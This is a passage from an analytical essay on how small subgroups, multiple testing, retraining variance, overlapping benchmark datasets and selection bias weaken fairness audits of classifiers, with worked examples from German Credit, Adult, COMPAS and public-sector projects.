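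A test set needs about 650 people with the outcome in each group to measure a difference in false negative rates to within five percentage points when both rates are near 30%. The entire German Credit dataset has only 109 women labeled as bad credit risks.

### From one random split to the next

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) show in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that an audit that ignores these margins can err in either direction. They trained a gradient-boosting model on 20 random splits of COMPAS and 20 of Adult, and compared each subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's. A common rule treats any difference above 10 points as unfair. One small COMPAS subgroup exceeded that threshold in roughly half the splits, while a significance test gave the same result in all of them. On Adult, the rule missed a difference of less than 10 points that was statistically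 significant because the group was large.

Their test uses a formula like the one above when the subgroup and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people. For smaller counts, it simulates selection rates that are plausible given the data and checks whether the middle 95% of the simulated differences includes zero.

Some groups are too small for any test to detect disadvantage. If a classifier marks 90% of the population negative, the smallest group in which Ferrara and colleagues' test can detect disadvantage has 35 members, all marked negative. Without any disadvantage, all 35 would be marked negative about 2.5% of the time. In a smaller group, "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence of fairness.

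Testing many groups for disparities can produce false alarms. The race, age and sex categories in COMPAS and their combinations define 83 groups, so testing each at the 5% level could produce about four false alarms even if the classifier treated every group alike. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a method by Cherian and Candès that addresses this by bounding the disparities in all groups at once.

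Rates in small groups also move in jumps. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, simulated samples of multiracial people from the census income data, where the selection rate is 23% overall. In small samples, adding one person could noticeably change the distribution of possible rates. A random sample of ten women from Adult would include no high earners about 30% of the time, leaving the TPR undefined. Briscoe and colleagues suggest stabilizing a small group's rates by borrowing information from other groups, but this could hide a real difference between the groups.

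Fairness measures are also imprecise when computed on a small sample from a large dataset. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) trained one classifier and recomputed its fairness measures on repeated samples of 1,000 rows. A sample of that size from Adult has about 37 high-earning women, so the margin of error on their false negative rate is 15 points, nearly as wide as in German Credit.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by dividing the rows into several parts and testing on each part in turn, after training on the rest. German Credit would then supply all 109 bad-risk women for testing, and the margin of error would fall from 16 points to about 9. However, the models share most of their training rows, so their results are correlated. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) proposes a method that accounts for this correlation when comparing two algorithms.

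### Retraining and preparation

All of these margins apply to a fixed classifier. Retraining it adds another source of variation. *Same Model, Different People* cites work by Ganesh and colleagues that found that random choices during training caused substantial differences in group fairness measures between runs.

Individual predictions can change between runs even when a group's error rate does not. A classifier with an FNR of 30% in every run may miss the same people each time or different ones. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports a lot of this variation and concludes that it is "arguably unreasonable to assign these metrics much value in practice". That conclusion seems too strong for comparisons of group averages, which can be stable, but the variation is a serious objection to calling the decisions themselves fair.

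Researchers add further variation when they prepare the data. The software that Simson and colleagues released with their 44 datasets offers two choices of columns, three ways to handle missing values, and two ways each to define the positive class, treat several protected attributes, group their values and encode categories. These options allow up to 96 versions of one dataset before anyone chooses a model.

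Researchers often don't report which version they used. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 articles. For 47 of them, they couldn't work out or even reasonably guess which protected attributes had been used. They also found that researchers commonly drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category. Both practices avoid wide margins of error, but dropping a group leaves its members out of the evaluation, and merging groups averages together people whom a classifier may treat very differently.

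### Why ten datasets are not ten tests

A result that recurs on ten datasets looks much stronger than one found on a single dataset, but the repetition adds less evidence the more the datasets share people, questions and history.

Adult and KDD Census-Income share a task and come from overlapping years of the same US population survey, so some respondents probably appear in both. ACSIncome uses a different survey and more recent years, but it has the same $50,000 cutoff and much the same features. If a fairness method works well on all three, that may be because it suits how education, occupation and working hours relate to American incomes.

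Le Quy and colleagues' fifteen datasets have other overlaps. The two COMPAS files describe many of the same defendants, and two files of student grades come from the same pair of Portuguese schools. If we count each of these pairs as one source, and do the same for Adult and KDD Census-Income, twelve sources remain. Eight of the fifteen files are from the United States. The newer collection of 44 datasets is more varied, but nearly 60% of it is also American.

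A standard formula gives a sense of how much overlap matters. If every pair of k results has correlation ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ten datasets and a correlation of 0.3, that is fewer than three. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true correlation presumably differs from one question to another.

Large benchmarks can also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Many of the 120 census tasks that Kenfack and colleagues built describe the same people, because each state supplies several tasks. The 118 articles that Fabris and colleagues found using Adult share one sample, so a method that happens to suit Adult's quirks could look good in all of them.

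The overlap matters for claims that algebra can't settle, such as which fairness methods work best or how much accuracy they cost.

### Who is missing from the data

Confidence intervals also assume that the rows are a random sample of the people a study is about, but in many of the standard datasets, an earlier decision determined who was included.

A bank can observe repayment only for people who received a loan. The base rates in lending data therefore describe borrowers, while a lender uses a score to decide about applicants. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 600 with a 10% risk of default and 400 with a 40% risk, so the base rate is 22% in both. The bank lends to everyone in group A but only to the safer applicants in group B.

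| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among applicants | 22% | 22% |
| Number of borrowers | 1,000 | 600 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 22% | 10% |

The recorded data now have a base-rate gap of 12 points and an odds ratio of 2.5, both caused by the bank's stricter treatment of group B. With other lending rules, the records could hide a real gap or reverse its direction. Credit Card Default has the same limitation. Its 30,000 rows give narrow margins of error, but they cover only people who already held a card.

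The Law School dataset covers students whom law schools had admitted. Their bar-exam pass rates depend on who applied, whom the schools accepted and where those students enrolled. These rates don't show how rejected applicants would have done, so a classifier that looks fair among admitted students might not be fair in admissions.

If a lending dataset includes only borrowers, collecting more rows by the same process won't add the rejected applicants. *From Fragile to Certified* calculates the worst unfairness possible in any population within a set distance of the sample. This worst case covers modest changes in who appears in the data, but rejected applicants may differ from borrowers by far more than the chosen distance.

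### Fairness in public-sector projects

The best-known evidence from outside the standard datasets comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020; journal version 2021). They used data from three projects with government agencies, and a public dataset so that others could reproduce part of the work. In each setting, a model ranks people, properties or funding requests by need, and a programme can help only those at the top.

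| Setting | Outcome predicted | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | Race and ethnicity | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Serious safety violation | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| Student support, El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students old for their grade, others | 0.71 |
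| School crowdfunding, United States | Request goes unfunded | Schools with more and less poverty | 0.83 |

Rodolfa and colleagues enforced equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold, so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in each group, while keeping the total number helped fixed. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, which is closer to real use than a random split.

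Before the adjustment, the models had large disparities. In the jail project, the chosen models identified a 40–100% larger share of the white people who were later booked than of the Black people who were later booked. The adjustment made the two shares nearly equal. In all four settings, the precision of the adjusted models stayed within one percentage point of that of the unadjusted models.

The high p-values alone would be weak evidence of no difference, because a study with few test periods can easily miss a real one. The small size of the change is more convincing. In the jail project, which had room for 500 people, one percentage point of precision is five people.

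Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy was small because the lists were short. Near the top of a ranking, people just above and just below the threshold are about equally likely to be in need, so swapping some of them changes accuracy little. The El Salvador project meets one of the conditions that Goethals and colleagues attached to this finding, a base rate well above the selection rate. It selected 10,000 of about 300,000 students, or about 3%, when national dropout rates were between 15% and 29%.

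Small group size was also a problem in the jail project, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of the data and their results varied more over time. Picking the best model separately for each group worked worse for them than using one model for everyone. The researchers think this method overestimated its precision for Hispanic people and therefore selected too few of them. When they resampled the data to make Hispanic people more than 20% of the population, the method became competitive.

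The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. It measures how one fairness criterion, equal TPRs, affects precision for everyone together, so it doesn't show whether the groups were left with unequal PPVs. The researchers tested the adjusted thresholds on historical records, not in live programmes. San Jose ran a four-month field trial that confirmed the model's predictive accuracy but did not test the fairness adjustment. Selection could also affect the results, since a city learns about violations mainly where it sends inspectors.

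Rodolfa and colleagues could also choose and retrain their own models. An organisation that buys predictions from a vendor may be able to adjust only the outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines this situation by applying several such adjustments to an early warning system and calculating 216 confidence intervals for the results. The test set included 42 people of unknown gender, so a selection rate near 50% for that group has a margin of error of 15 points.

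Two methods in *Fairness Theatre* originally treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, whatever its selection rate. One of them, Reject Option, changed 1,688 decisions when the protected attribute was gender. The unknown-gender category had only 42 people, so nearly all of those changes presumably affected people outside the group the method treated as disadvantaged.
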